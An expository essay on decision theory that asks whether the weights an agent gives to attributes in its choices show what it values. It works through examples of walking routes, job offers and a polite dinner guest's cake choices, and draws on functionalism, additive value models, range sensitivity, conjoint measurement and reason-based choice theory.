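# Weighting one attribute more than another: what choices show about what an agent values

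## What weighting and valuing mean

Decision theory studies how agents choose among options and how they would choose if they were consistent. Options often differ in several ways. For example, one job may pay more while another is closer to home. An agent who accepts lower pay for a shorter commute weights the commute more heavily than the pay, at least for differences of that size. Economists estimate such weights from purchases, psychologists from laboratory choices, and biologists from what animals will put up with to reach food or shelter.

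The definition of a weight doesn't refer to thoughts or feelings. Valuing, as most people use the word, is a state of mind in which someone cares about something as worthwhile. In conversation, people easily treat the two as the same. When a colleague takes the nearer job, they say that she values her time more than money. Whether they are right to say so depends on what a weight measures and what valuing is.

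### A walk to work

A woman can walk to work by a river path or along the main road. These options differ in quiet and in walking time. An attribute is a way in which options differ that may matter to the chooser, and an option's level is how much of the attribute it has. The path has a high level of quiet and the road a low one. On ordinary days the path takes 10 minutes longer than the road, and she takes the path. When the council closes a footbridge, the detour makes the path 25 minutes longer than the road, and she takes the road.

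If the path were both quieter and quicker, her taking it would show nothing about how she weighs quiet against time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a set of considerations "conflict free" if no two of them rank a pair of options in opposite ways, and its rule for combining them needs no weights. Weights are needed only when attributes favor different options, as they do here. The quieter path takes longer, so the walker's choice is a trade-off.

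Her two choices put a bracket around what quiet is worth to her. The whole difference in quiet between path and road is worth at least 10 minutes of her time and at most 25. A trial at 17 or 18 minutes would roughly halve the bracket, and one more after that would bring it down to about four minutes. This is a crude version of a rate of substitution, the amount of one attribute an agent would give up for one more unit of another, with the step from noisy road to quiet path as the unit. (A proper formula needs a finer unit and some assumptions about how attributes combine.)

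Weighting shows in which option an agent takes when no option is best on every attribute, and in how that choice shifts when the amounts of the attributes change. The walker's choices have both features. The amount of quiet should matter to her as well as the minutes. If the council banned lorries from the road on Fridays, the gap in quiet would shrink, and a shorter detour than before should be enough to make her take the road. Someone who takes the path however long it gets also chooses quiet over time when they conflict, but does not respond to the length of the detour. Decision theorists call this lexicographic choice: the most important attribute decides, and the others only break ties.

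### Choices she did not make

A single choice shows very little. The walker's choice on the ordinary morning puts the value of quiet at 10 minutes or more, with no upper limit, so the walker might give up 11 minutes for it or two hours. The walker might instead go to the river for the herons, or might not be comparing anything. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that some choices are habitual and others follow long deliberation, and that people may act on impulse, from a sense of obligation or by calculation. The choice on the morning of the closed footbridge helps, because it sets an upper limit and because a walker acting purely on habit would probably have kept to the river.

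Strictly, even two choices are not enough to show that quiet is worth between 10 and 25 minutes to her, because she made them on different days. Suppose the ordinary morning was a Monday and the footbridge was closed on Thursday. The estimate applies both limits to her at one time, but the upper limit holds for Monday only if she *would* have taken the road that day had the footbridge been closed, and nobody observed that. She may have grown tired of the river by Thursday, in which case the choices reflect a change of mind and don't bracket a single value. The estimate also covers detours she has never faced. It implies that she would take the path if it were 8 minutes longer and the road if the path were 40 minutes longer.

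So saying that an agent responds to levels is partly a claim about choices it hasn't made. Many ordinary properties are like this. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, give the example of sugar, which is soluble even while dry in the packet because of what would happen if someone put it in water. They explain a disposition as a conditional: if a certain condition holds, the object or agent will enter a certain state, or is likely to. A weight summarizes many such conditionals about an agent's choices. Since these conditionals can describe what is only likely, the walker can occasionally take the road without any change in how she weights quiet.

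The formal theory of choice also covers choices that an agent never faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a choice function as a rule that picks out, from every subset of the possible options, those that a deliberating agent has not ruled out. Ten options have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and nobody faces them all. Economists who want to keep mental states out of their theories also count hypothetical choices. On the behavioural reading of preference, as Thoma describes it, an agent prefers one outcome to another roughly when it chooses that outcome if both are available, or would do so hypothetically. Referring to hypothetical choices therefore doesn't assume a mind, just as calling sugar soluble doesn't. But because a weight covers these choices, it goes beyond the record of what the agent did, and someone who ascribes it can be wrong.

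### What valuing includes

Valuing something usually involves more than choosing it. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out four conditions that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler places on valuing something for its own sake. The person believes that the thing is good or worthy, is prone to various emotions about it, experiences those emotions as merited, and tends to treat considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. If the walker values quiet in this sense, she will be annoyed when the council allows motorbikes on the path, think her annoyance fair, and treat quiet as a reason when choosing a flat. Jahn and Beck give a similar list of behavioural, emotional and deliberative dispositions, and allow that a person can value something while having them imperfectly. Philosophers disagree about which of these elements are essential. Kubala drops the belief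 condition, using the example of Rafael, an imagined man who gets swept up in a football tournament, suffers when Germany loses, and finds his disappointment appropriate, but still denies that football is worth anything. In the more familiar reverse case, a reader judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but does not care about them at all.

### Functionalism and Lewis's platitudes

A route-planning program could add 18 minutes to the length of any noisy route and then select the route with the lowest total. It would select the quiet path when the path is 10 minutes longer than the noisy road, but the road when the path is 25 minutes longer. The program would match the walker's choices on both mornings and have both marks of weighting. Most people would deny that it values quiet, but functionalism about the mind is the main reason not to conclude too quickly that weights are the wrong kind of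 thing to count as valuing.

Functionalists hold that a state is a particular mental state because of what it does, whatever it is made of and, on most versions, however it feels. Similarly, some clocks run on springs and others on quartz, but all are clocks because they keep time. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a Texas Instruments 58C calculator, in which a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. The hardware state counts as storing that number because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe the roles of mental states in broad terms, with beliefs representing features of the world from the agent's perspective and preferences motivating the agent's actions. For a functionalist, a state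 is a belief or a preference because it has one of those roles.

A functional account of valuing that includes emotion and deliberation along with choice requires much more than weights. A narrower account counts only effects on choices, and weights could satisfy it. The route-planning program would then count as valuing too, which one can take as a refutation of the narrow account or accept as a surprising consequence.

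Lewis imagines a defective 58C in which the hardware state no longer has its usual effects. He thinks the state still counts as storing the number, because that is its role in calculators of this model generally. By the same reasoning, a person could be in the state of valuing quiet even if a fault peculiar to her stops that state from moving her towards the river. Lewis admits that this fits badly with another thought people have, that what someone values now should not depend on what causes what in other people. He calls his position a compromise between the two.

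The link from functionalism to decision theory goes back to Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis asks what would make the interpreter's answer correct. He replies that common sense contains a theory of persons, made up of platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to one another, to perception and to action. A system of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to that theory.

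One principle of the theory is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis hopes to spell this out in terms of decision theory. Of all the things Karl could do at a given time, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values to him of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability he gives it. Lewis has just barred specialist science from the theory of persons on the ground that it would change the subject, but he does not count decision theory, without the frills, as specialist science, because it only works out systematically what follows from some "well-chosen platitudes" about what people believe, want, prefer and choose. For example, everyone knows that a walker who likes quiet and dislikes wasting time will take a quiet path if it is not too much longer. If the walker gives quiet a weight of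 18 minutes, "too much longer" means more than 18 minutes longer.

The principle about good reasons is one of six in the paper, so the remark does not mean that fit with choice is enough. Another of the six, which Lewis calls the Principle of Charity, requires the interpreter to represent Karl as desiring what the interpreter thinks he ought to desire, with allowance for Karl's history. The walker's case shows why such a principle is needed. Suppose she doesn't care about quiet and wants to arrive as close as possible to ten minutes later than the road would get her there. That desire predicts both of her choices, so an interpreter who rejects it does so because it is a bizarre thing to want.

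Thoma argues that it is a mistake to describe decision theory as refined common sense, though Thoma reports that nearly all decision theorists and philosophers of the social sciences see it that way. Everyday explanations of action cite coarse attitudes, such as a desire to drink some coffee. Preferences in decision theory are about finely described options, such as coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. The walker's liking for quiet is coarse, while her preference for the path when it is 10 minutes longer, on a dry morning with no early meeting, is fine-grained. If Thoma is right, the liking does not appear in the formal model, and an observer has to infer it from a pattern of many fine-grained preferences.

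### Three claims about weights and valuing

Suppose more mornings of observation establish that quiet is worth 18 minutes to the walker. Someone who says this figure is, or isn't, connected with what she values could mean at least three things.

1. The constitutive claim: having such weights is what valuing consists in. Once they are in place, there is no further fact about whether she values quiet.
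2. The evidential claim: the weight is evidence that she values quiet. Her valuing is something else, which normally helps to produce the choices.
3. The summary claim: the weight only summarises her choices, including the ones she would make.

The difference between constituting valuing and indicating it is easy to miss in ordinary cases, where the weight and the valuing occur together. Dietrich and List draw the same distinction for preferences in general. Having the role of a preference may be all there is to being that mental state, or it may merely indicate the state, and their own argument relies on the weaker, second option. Jahn and Beck describe a case in which the two views can give different answers. Barak has long been a devoted partner to Abby. He becomes severely depressed, stops making an effort, hardly reacts to her good or bad news, and no longer gives her needs special weight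 in his decisions. He still says, sincerely, that he values the partnership. He has stopped valuing it if valuing consists in the dispositions he has lost, but if those are only effects of valuing, he may still value it, and his sincere statement is a reason to think he does. The claim that weights constitute valuing relies more heavily on choice than anything in this example, because the dispositions Barak has lost include emotional ones, which a weight does not cover.

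Dietrich and List compare the study of preferences with archaeology, which uses evidence such as pots and pans to learn how people lived. A pot is strong evidence of cooking if little else would explain why it was there. Similarly, the weight an agent gives an attribute is strong evidence that the agent values that attribute if little else would explain the weight.

The summary claim belongs with behaviourism about preference, the view that ascribing preferences only redescribes patterns of choice. Mentalists reject this view because they take preferences to be real mental states that help to cause choices. The summary claim does not by itself imply that weights are no guide to the mind. Someone who accepts it about the weight can still use the weight as evidence of a state of mind, just as a footprint is only a dent in the mud but is still evidence of a foot. Thoma holds a view of this kind,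 on which preferences redescribe choices and we have to infer people's underlying desires from them.

Different findings would therefore count against each claim. An agent who has the weight but plainly does not value the thing, or who values it without having the weight, is a counterexample to the constitutive claim. A few such agents would not refute the evidential claim if they are rare or easy to recognise, but that claim would be weaker if quite different processes routinely produced the same weight. The summary claim, that the weight describes only the agent's choices, would be harder to maintain if the figure of 18 minutes helped to predict how the walker feels about motorbikes on the path as well as which way she walks.

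## Two job offers: defining and measuring a weight

The walker's two choices put the value of quiet between 10 and 25 minutes. An observer can be more exact when both attributes are numerical. Suppose an applicant has two job offers that differ only in pay and holiday. The first pays $12,000 a month with 20 days' holiday a year, and the second pays $15,000 a month with 10 days. She is indifferent between them, meaning that she would take either, and an extra $50 a month on one would be enough to make her choose it.

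### What a day of holiday is worth

If the applicant moves from the first offer to the second, she gains $3,000 a month and loses 10 days of holiday, and for her the gain exactly makes up for the loss. If her values are linear, so that each extra dollar matters as much to her as the previous dollar and each extra day as much as the previous day, then a day of holiday is worth $300 of monthly pay to her. This is her rate of substitution between the two attributes.

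A single pair of offers doesn't establish that her values are linear. She might value the step from 10 to 15 days at $2,000 a month and the step from 15 to 20 at only $1,000. She would still be indifferent between the two offers, but her rate would be $400 a day for the first five days and $200 a day for the next five. A third offer of $13,500 with 15 days would distinguish these cases, because she would be indifferent among all three offers if her values are linear but would prefer the third if the early days matter more to her. A rate of substitution therefore holds at a particular salary and amount of holiday, and it is the same everywhere only if values are linear.

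### The additive model

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with complicated choices, usually write such preferences as an additive model:

V = w1·v1(x1) + w2·v2(x2)

Here x1 is the salary and x2 is the number of days. The functions v1 and v2 turn these levels into values from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The multipliers w1 and w2 are the scaled weights, which analysts usually choose to add up to 1. V is the value of the whole job.

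Suppose the analyst considers only salaries from $12,000 to $15,000 and holidays from 10 to 20 days. The first offer has the worst salary and the most holiday, so its value is w2. The second has the best salary and the least holiday, so its value is w1. The applicant is indifferent between them, so w1 = w2, and each weight is 0.5.

Suppose the analyst now extends the model to cover other jobs, with salaries from $10,000 to $20,000. The full step in salary is now worth $10,000 a month to the applicant, while the full step in holiday is still worth 10 days at $300, or $3,000. The ratio of the weights is therefore 10 to 3, which makes salary's weight 10/13, or about 0.77. The two original offers still have the same value in the model. On the new scale $12,000 has a value of 0.2 and $15,000 a value of 0.5, so the first offer gets 2/13 + 3/13 and the second gets 5/13. Salary has gone from equal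 weight to more than three times the weight of holiday, although the applicant's preferences have not changed.

"She weights salary more" is incomplete without saying which difference in salary is being compared with which difference in holiday. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job-seeker who says that her most important goal is to maximise her salary, but who would not take a job that paid 10 Finnish marks more if it were otherwise worse than the rest. Pöyhönen's definition of a weight specifies the difference, since the weight reflects the relative importance of the change from an attribute's worst level to its best.

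Coefficients depend on the units chosen, so an analyst cannot avoid ranges by working with plain dollars and days. In those units, the applicant's preferences fit the formula V = 1 × (salary in dollars) + 300 × (days), which gives both offers 18,000. Holiday's coefficient is much larger than salary's. But if the analyst enters salary in thousands of dollars, its coefficient becomes 1,000 while holiday's stays at 300, and salary seems to matter more. The table gives four descriptions of the same applicant.

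| How the analyst measures salary | Number on salary | Number on holiday | Larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | 1 | 300 | Holiday |
| In thousands of dollars | 1,000 | 300 | Salary |
| From 0 at $12,000 to 1 at $15,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| From 0 at $10,000 to 1 at $20,000 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Salary |

(In the last two rows, holiday runs from 0 at 10 days to 1 at 20 days.)

### Comparisons that don't depend on the scale

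Some comparisons of weights come out the same however the analyst sets up the scales. Suppose the applicant would give up $300 a month for a day of holiday and a colleague would give up $500. The colleague weights holiday more heavily relative to pay than she does. If the analyst counts holiday in five-day weeks, the rates become $1,500 and $2,500, and the colleague's is still higher in the same proportion. But the comparison doesn't show whether the colleague cares more about holiday or less about money, because a rate only relates one attribute to the other and either explanation fits.

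The same applies to one person at two times. If the applicant's rate rises from $300 to $450 after she has a child, she now weights holiday more heavily relative to pay. When values are not linear, the observer has to compare the rates at the same levels of pay and holiday. Otherwise, a person who moves from a job with 10 days' holiday to one with 30 might appear to weight holiday less than before, when she only has less use for a thirty-first day than for an eleventh.

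Statements about swings also stay true when the units change, provided that they give both ends of each swing. For example, the applicant cares more about going from 10 to 20 days' holiday than about going from $12,000 to $14,000 in salary. Lexicographic priority can be stated without specifying any levels. Someone who uses holiday only to break ties puts salary first in any currency and over any range. People who say that money always comes first seem to be describing this pattern, but few of them would give up ten days' holiday for an extra dollar a month.

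### Asking people for their weights

Since a scaled weight depends on the range, an analyst who asks someone for a weight has to include the range in the question. Swing weighting does this by having the person imagine an option that is worst on every attribute. For the applicant, with the wider range of salaries, this is a job that pays $10,000 with 10 days' holiday. The analyst asks which attribute she would raise to its best level if she could raise only one. She picks salary, since the step to $20,000 is worth more to her than 10 extra days, and the analyst gives that swing 100 points. The analyst then asks her to score the swing in holiday relative to that 100. If she answers consistently, she gives it 30. Dividing each score by the total of 130 gives weights of 0.77 for salary and 0.23 for holiday, as before.

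Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* set out the theory behind these models, had a method that finds weights from a tradeoff instead of ratings. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) describe it step by step in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. The analyst fixes the ranges and finds the attribute whose full swing matters most, which here is salary. The applicant then compares two imaginary jobs. One has the lowest salary and the most holiday, $10,000 with 20 days. The other has the least holiday, and she adjusts its salary until she is indifferent between the two, at $13,000. That salary is three tenths of the way up the scale, so holiday's weight is 0.3 times salary's. Because the weights add up to 1, salary's is again 10/13.

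The measured weights vary with the procedure, even though the two methods must agree in theory. In a study with 336 participants, Sun and his co-authors found that the weights depended on which attribute the analyst used as the reference.

### Whether people adjust their weights to the range

In the additive model, how a weight should change also follows from the change in range. With linear values, the analyst multiplies the old weight by the new range divided by the old one, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. When the salary range goes from wide back to narrow, salary's weight of 10/13 is multiplied by 0.3. The result is 3/13, the same as holiday's weight, so rescaling gives 0.5 each. If the applicant kept salary's weight at 0.77, the second offer would score 0.77 and the first 0.23, although she is indifferent between them.

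Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested whether people make this adjustment. Students rated the importance of six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant. They rated them again after the experimenters widened or narrowed the range of one attribute in each problem. The experimenters told them to take ranges into account. The 20 students who gave usable answers produced 40 revised weights, of which only 19 moved in the right direction and one was correct. The required changes were small, though, so random variation in the students' answers could have hidden some real adjustment.

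The second experiment ruled out that excuse. The students saw three cars described by mileage and vehicle weight, and learned that the experimenter considered mileage twice as important, given cars that did 10 to 30 miles per gallon. In the scenario, someone then found a way to double every car's mileage, which made the range 20 to 60. Mileage should now have four times the weight of the other attribute, or 0.8 against 0.2. Of 34 students, 24 answered that nothing should change, and 5 gave the right figures. Another group of 35 was told that the weights should change but did no better, with 14 moving them in the wrong direction and 7 in the right one.

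Later researchers measured the shortfall with an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, found too little adjustment with both of the methods they tried. The shortfall was smaller when they estimated the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios of importance directly. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists their index values as running from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34. (Elsewhere in the article Monat puts the typical adjustment at half of what the model requires, which is hard to square with that mean.)

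Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for weights. By Monat's figures, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions like Keeney and Raiffa's. Fischer argues that people take account of the range to the extent that the task makes them compare a difference on one attribute with a difference on another. Trade-off questions consist entirely of such comparisons, whereas rating importance hardly requires them.

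Errors of this size can change which option ranks first. Monat describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 when choosing among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the model stretches that $200 difference over the whole scale and the weight stays at 0.7, the cheapest car ranks first, although it has the worst mileage and style and no better performance than the car costing $100 more. It still ranks first, narrowly, if the buyer adjusts the weights with an index of 0.62. But the choice is often less sensitive to errors in the weights. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights led to a different best option than the correct weights did in only 3 of 40 cases.

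Monat thinks these results show that people have a sensible idea of importance that doesn't refer to the options in front of them, rather than that they are bad at arithmetic. On this view, analysts should leave the stated weights alone and let people set the ends of each scale from their own experience of good and bad prices. Monat tested this method with 42 students and staff on a car problem designed to be awkward for swing weighting. Monat's method ranked the cars as expected for everyone, while swing weighting put the worst car above the second best for six people. The weights still depend on a range, but the range is now the one the buyer has in mind. The highest price that participants could imagine for an ordinary family car varied from $22,000 to $60,000, so two people who both gave a weight of 0.7 could have had quite different rates of substitution.

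Experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, which Monat also describes, fit the second reading. Participants ignored ranges in five of the six studies. The exception used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, for which participants had no familiar range to use instead. Stewart and Ely had suggested in 1984 that people who fail to adjust for range are reporting general values or attitudes, not specific trade-offs. If so, a stated importance of 0.7 may be closer than a scaled weight to what most people mean by valuing, but it is a poor guide to what the person will give up. The experiments do not rule out the first reading, and the doubled-mileage problem looks more like a failure of arithmetic than evidence of anyone's values.

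### Getting an additive model from choices alone

So far the additive model has been an assumption. It would be a weak basis for claims about an agent if convenience were the only reason to use it. The economist Gérard Debreu, in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey, in 1964, independently worked out when choices alone justify the model. Their theory is now called conjoint measurement.

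Nobody can measure satisfaction the way people measure length. Adding two lengths makes sense because laying two rods end to end gives their combined length. There is no similar way to combine the satisfaction of a salary with the satisfaction of a holiday. But an observer can find out how an agent ranks whole jobs, each with a salary and a number of days' holiday. Debreu, Luce and Tukey showed that if this ranking meets certain conditions, one can assign a number to each salary and each holiday so that the sums rank the jobs in the same order.

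The simplest condition is independence. If the applicant prefers $15,000 to $12,000 when both jobs have 10 days' holiday, she must also prefer it when both have 20. A more demanding condition, double cancellation, concerns three salaries, a, b and c, and three amounts of holiday, x, y and z. Write (a, y) for the job with salary a and holiday y. Then:

If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, x).

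To see why an additive agent has to obey this, let f be what a salary contributes to the total and g what a holiday contributes. The two premises become:

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y)

Adding the left sides together and the right sides together gives:

f(a) + g(y) + f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(b) + g(x) + f(c) + g(y)

The terms f(b) and g(y) appear on both sides, so they cancel, which gives the condition its name. This leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion.

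The applicant passes this test. Let the salaries a, b and c be $18,000, $15,000 and $12,000, and the holidays x, y and z be 30, 20 and 10 days. She values a day of holiday at $300, so she is indifferent between $18,000 with 20 days and $15,000 with 30, and also between $15,000 with 10 days and $12,000 with 20. She should then find $18,000 with 10 days at least as good as $12,000 with 30, and she does, because she is indifferent between them.

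A keen traveller fails this condition. He cares only about how many ten-day trips he can take in a year, and each trip needs both time and money. A salary of $12,000 pays for one trip, $15,000 for two and $18,000 for three. In this example, a, b and c are $15,000, $12,000 and $18,000, and x, y and z are 30, 10 and 20 days.

- $15,000 with 10 days gives him one trip, and so does $12,000 with 30 days, so the first is at least as good as the second.
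- $12,000 with 20 days gives him one trip, and so does $18,000 with 10 days, so again the first is at least as good.
- Double cancellation then requires $15,000 with 20 days to be at least as good as $18,000 with 30 days. But the first gives him two trips and the second three.

No additive model fits him, whatever numbers it uses, because pay and holiday are complements for him. Each is useful to him only with the other. His preferences also violate independence, because a rise from $12,000 to $18,000 does nothing for him if he has 10 days' holiday but a great deal if he has 30. He has no single weight for holiday, since an extra ten days on top of ten is worth nothing to him at $12,000 a month but a whole trip at $18,000.

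The theorem also requires two conditions that no finite set of choices can test directly. Roughly, for any change in holiday some change in salary must exactly make up for it, and enough small steps in salary must add up to any large one. Someone who chooses lexicographically, with salary first, satisfies double cancellation but violates the first of these conditions, because no amount of holiday makes up for a lost dollar. But if the offers include only three salaries and three amounts of holiday, an additive model with a large enough weight on salary would match all of that person's choices.

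When all the conditions hold, the ranking determines the additive model except for the zero point of each attribute and the unit that both attributes share. Changing these doesn't affect the ratio between any two swings, so the scaled weights are fixed once the ranges are set. Someone who had only watched the applicant choose, and knew nothing about her thoughts, could therefore arrive at 10/13. In practice, an analyst usually has to estimate weights from choices that are not fully consistent.

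### Two formulas for the same preferences

Another applicant ranks jobs by multiplying salary by days of holiday. The offer of $12,000 with 20 days scores 240,000, and the offer of $15,000 with 10 days scores 150,000, so he takes the first. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so ranking jobs by log(salary) + log(days) gives the same order as salary × days. He therefore satisfies double cancellation, and an additive model fits him. Over the original ranges, the model's scaled weights are 0.24 for salary and 0.76 for holiday.

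The analyst can also turn the first applicant's sum, salary plus 300 times days, into a product by raising a fixed number to the power of each part and multiplying the results. The analyst therefore cannot conclude from choices among jobs that she adds and he multiplies.

The two formulas imply different things about how he values time off. In the product, going from 10 to 20 days adds 120,000 at a salary of $12,000 and 150,000 at $15,000, as if time off were worth more to him when he is better paid. In the sum of logarithms, the same step adds the same amount at either salary. Sun and colleagues list this property, which decision analysts call difference independence, among the assumptions of the additive model. A ranking alone can't show whether it holds, because it concerns how large the differences between options are to the agent.

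His rates of substitution are the same under either formula. A small amount of extra holiday is worth his salary divided by his days of holiday, which is $600 a day at the first offer and $1,500 a day at the second. All formulas that rank the jobs the same way must agree on these rates, because the rates describe which jobs he finds equally good.

Richer data can sometimes separate adding from multiplying. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, study agents who notice each attribute only some of the time. One of their rules multiplies attention across attributes and the other averages it. In their example with three options and two attributes, the agent notices the attributes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Under the multiplying rule, the agent chooses the options with probabilities of 0.03, 0.18 and 0.01,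 and otherwise stays with a default. Under the averaging rule, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.325 and 0.125. An observer could tell these apart, partly because the rules also differ in how they credit an option that is not the best on an attribute. The observer would also need to know how often the agent chooses each option when only a particular attribute is considered. A shop whose customers filter products by one feature at a time might have such records, but an employer who sees only which of two jobs an applicant accepts does not.

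### Being representable and being so

Results like those of Debreu, Luce and Tukey are called representation theorems. They show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, a formula of a certain kind represents those preferences. Philosophers have mostly argued about the theorems for expected utility, which derive probabilities and utilities from preferences among gambles. Some hope to use these theorems to say what degrees of belief and desire are. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that this can't work, and their main objection applies equally to additive weights.

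They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. Similarly, a theorem showing that an agent can be represented as maximising some quantity does not show whether the agent has that quantity in mind. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to behave, unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but keeps acting to protect her. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, because it derives them only from his preferences.

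To close the gap, a defender has to add an assumption that links the numbers to the mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if the assumption is empirical, the evidence is against it, and if it isn't, the resulting view is uninteresting. Against the empirical version, they note that beliefs and desires are tied to fear, anger, memory and perception as well as to preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. It would be surprising if preferences alone determined what such people believe and want. The choice between sums and products strengthens the critics' case, because even if an agent has one of these formulas in mind, her choices don't show which.

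One reply from defenders is that the Holmes of the story is impossible, because a state that never moves him to harm Adler and always moves him to protect her is not a desire to harm her. This is close to the functionalism of the previous section. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is the kind of extra assumption they were asking for. They are right that the theorem does not supply it, but functionalists never expected it to. Lewis's theory of persons, for instance, also covers what it would be reasonable to want, and could favour one formula over another when choices do not decide between them.

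Others treat the numbers as useful constructs that don't describe anything real. Meacham and Weisberg reply that constructs also have to fit the evidence. David Christensen and Lyle Zynda have argued that the theorems can instead help to justify rules about what people ought to believe and do. Even if they are right, that is little help to someone who wants to know whether the applicant values her holidays.

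A more modest reply is to claim only what all the formulas for the same preferences have in common. They all give the applicant a rate of $300 a day, but some add and others multiply, so the reply can include the rate but not the claim that she adds rather than multiplies. This answers the objection about sums and products but not the one about the bank machine, because a version of the route-planning program that sorted jobs would have the same rate as the applicant under every formula.

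## The smaller slice of cake: which attributes the chooser cares about

The analyst estimated the job applicant's weights for pay and holiday because those were the attributes used to describe the jobs. If the applicant had also cared about the view from the office, her choices might have looked erratic to an analyst who had left views out. An analyst has to decide which attributes to include before estimating their weights, and a wrong list can make a sensible person look inconsistent.

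### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, discusses people whose manners make their choices seem inconsistent. In the best-known example, a dinner guest wants as much cake as he can politely have, but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. He takes the small slice when the host offers only a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when the host also offers a large one.

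These choices break a rule that economists call Chernoff's condition, or property alpha. Under this rule, someone who chooses an option from a set should still choose it after some of the other options are removed. The guest takes the medium slice from the plate of three, so he should still take it if the host removes the large slice, but he takes the small one. No ranking of the slices by size fits both choices, because he seems to prefer medium to small on one plate and small to medium on the other. The condition is the least demanding of the four standard consistency conditions that Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) set out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. Baccelli (2013) points out in *Le comportement et le concept de choix* that the guest breaks it repeatedly, because he moves up a size each time the host adds a larger slice.

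The guest's choices make sense once the description of each slice includes whether it is the largest on offer.

| On the plate | Small slice | Medium slice | Large slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slices | Small, not the largest (he takes this) | Medium, the largest | None |
| Three slices | Small, not the largest | Medium, not the largest (he takes this) | Large, the largest |

From the plate of two, he prefers the small slice to the medium one, which is the largest there. From the plate of three, he prefers the medium slice to the small one, and neither is the largest. These preferences don't conflict, because the medium slice is the largest on only one of the plates.

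Baccelli gets the same result by describing the slices only by their rank in size, so that the guest always takes the second largest. A guest could still break the consistency condition under this description, for example by taking the second largest of three slices but the largest of four.

Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Baccelli supports this by imagining that each of Sen's choosers has a twin who makes the same choices without the same concerns. The polite guest's twin doesn't care about manners and just wants cake, so his choices are incoherent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how to redescribe options so that the choices of people like the guest are consistent, but they agree that Sen's point still holds, because finding the right description requires knowing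 what the guest cares about. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer weights from choices alone, since the choices don't show which attributes the chooser cares about.

### Dietrich and List's reason-based theory

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, make the list of attributes an explicit part of the theory. They call attributes properties, and treat each one as something that an option either has or lacks. The theory has five parts:

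- The options are the things on offer as an outside observer would describe them, such as three slices of cake.
- A context is a situation in which the agent chooses. It determines which options are available, and it can include other circumstances, such as background music.
- A property can belong to an option by itself ("medium"), to the context ("there is chocolate on the table") or to the relation between them ("the largest on offer").
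- The motivational salience function gives, for each context, the set of properties that motivate the agent there.
- The fundamental preference relation is a ranking of bundles of properties, and it stays the same in every context.

Let P(x, K) be the set of properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) the set of properties that motivate the agent in K. The agent sees x as the overlap of these sets, P(x, K) ∩ M(K), and chooses the option whose overlap ranks highest.

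The same four properties motivate the guest in every context: small, medium, large and polite, where "polite" means not being the largest on offer. Dietrich and List have a character called Polite Pauline, who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind from a basket, and the ranking they give her also works for him:

{large, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {large} > {medium} > {small}

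When the plate has two slices, he sees {small, polite} and {medium}, so he takes the small slice. When it has three, he sees {small, polite}, {medium, polite} and {large}, so he takes the medium one.

In this ranking, politeness has lexicographic priority over size, but the guest's two choices don't establish that. Suppose he values the sizes at 1, 2 and 3 and adds a fixed amount p when a choice is polite. He takes the small slice over the medium one if 1 + p is more than 2, and the medium over the large if 2 + p is more than 3. Both choices therefore show only that politeness is worth more to him than one step in size. Offering him just a small and a large slice would show whether it is worth more than two steps.

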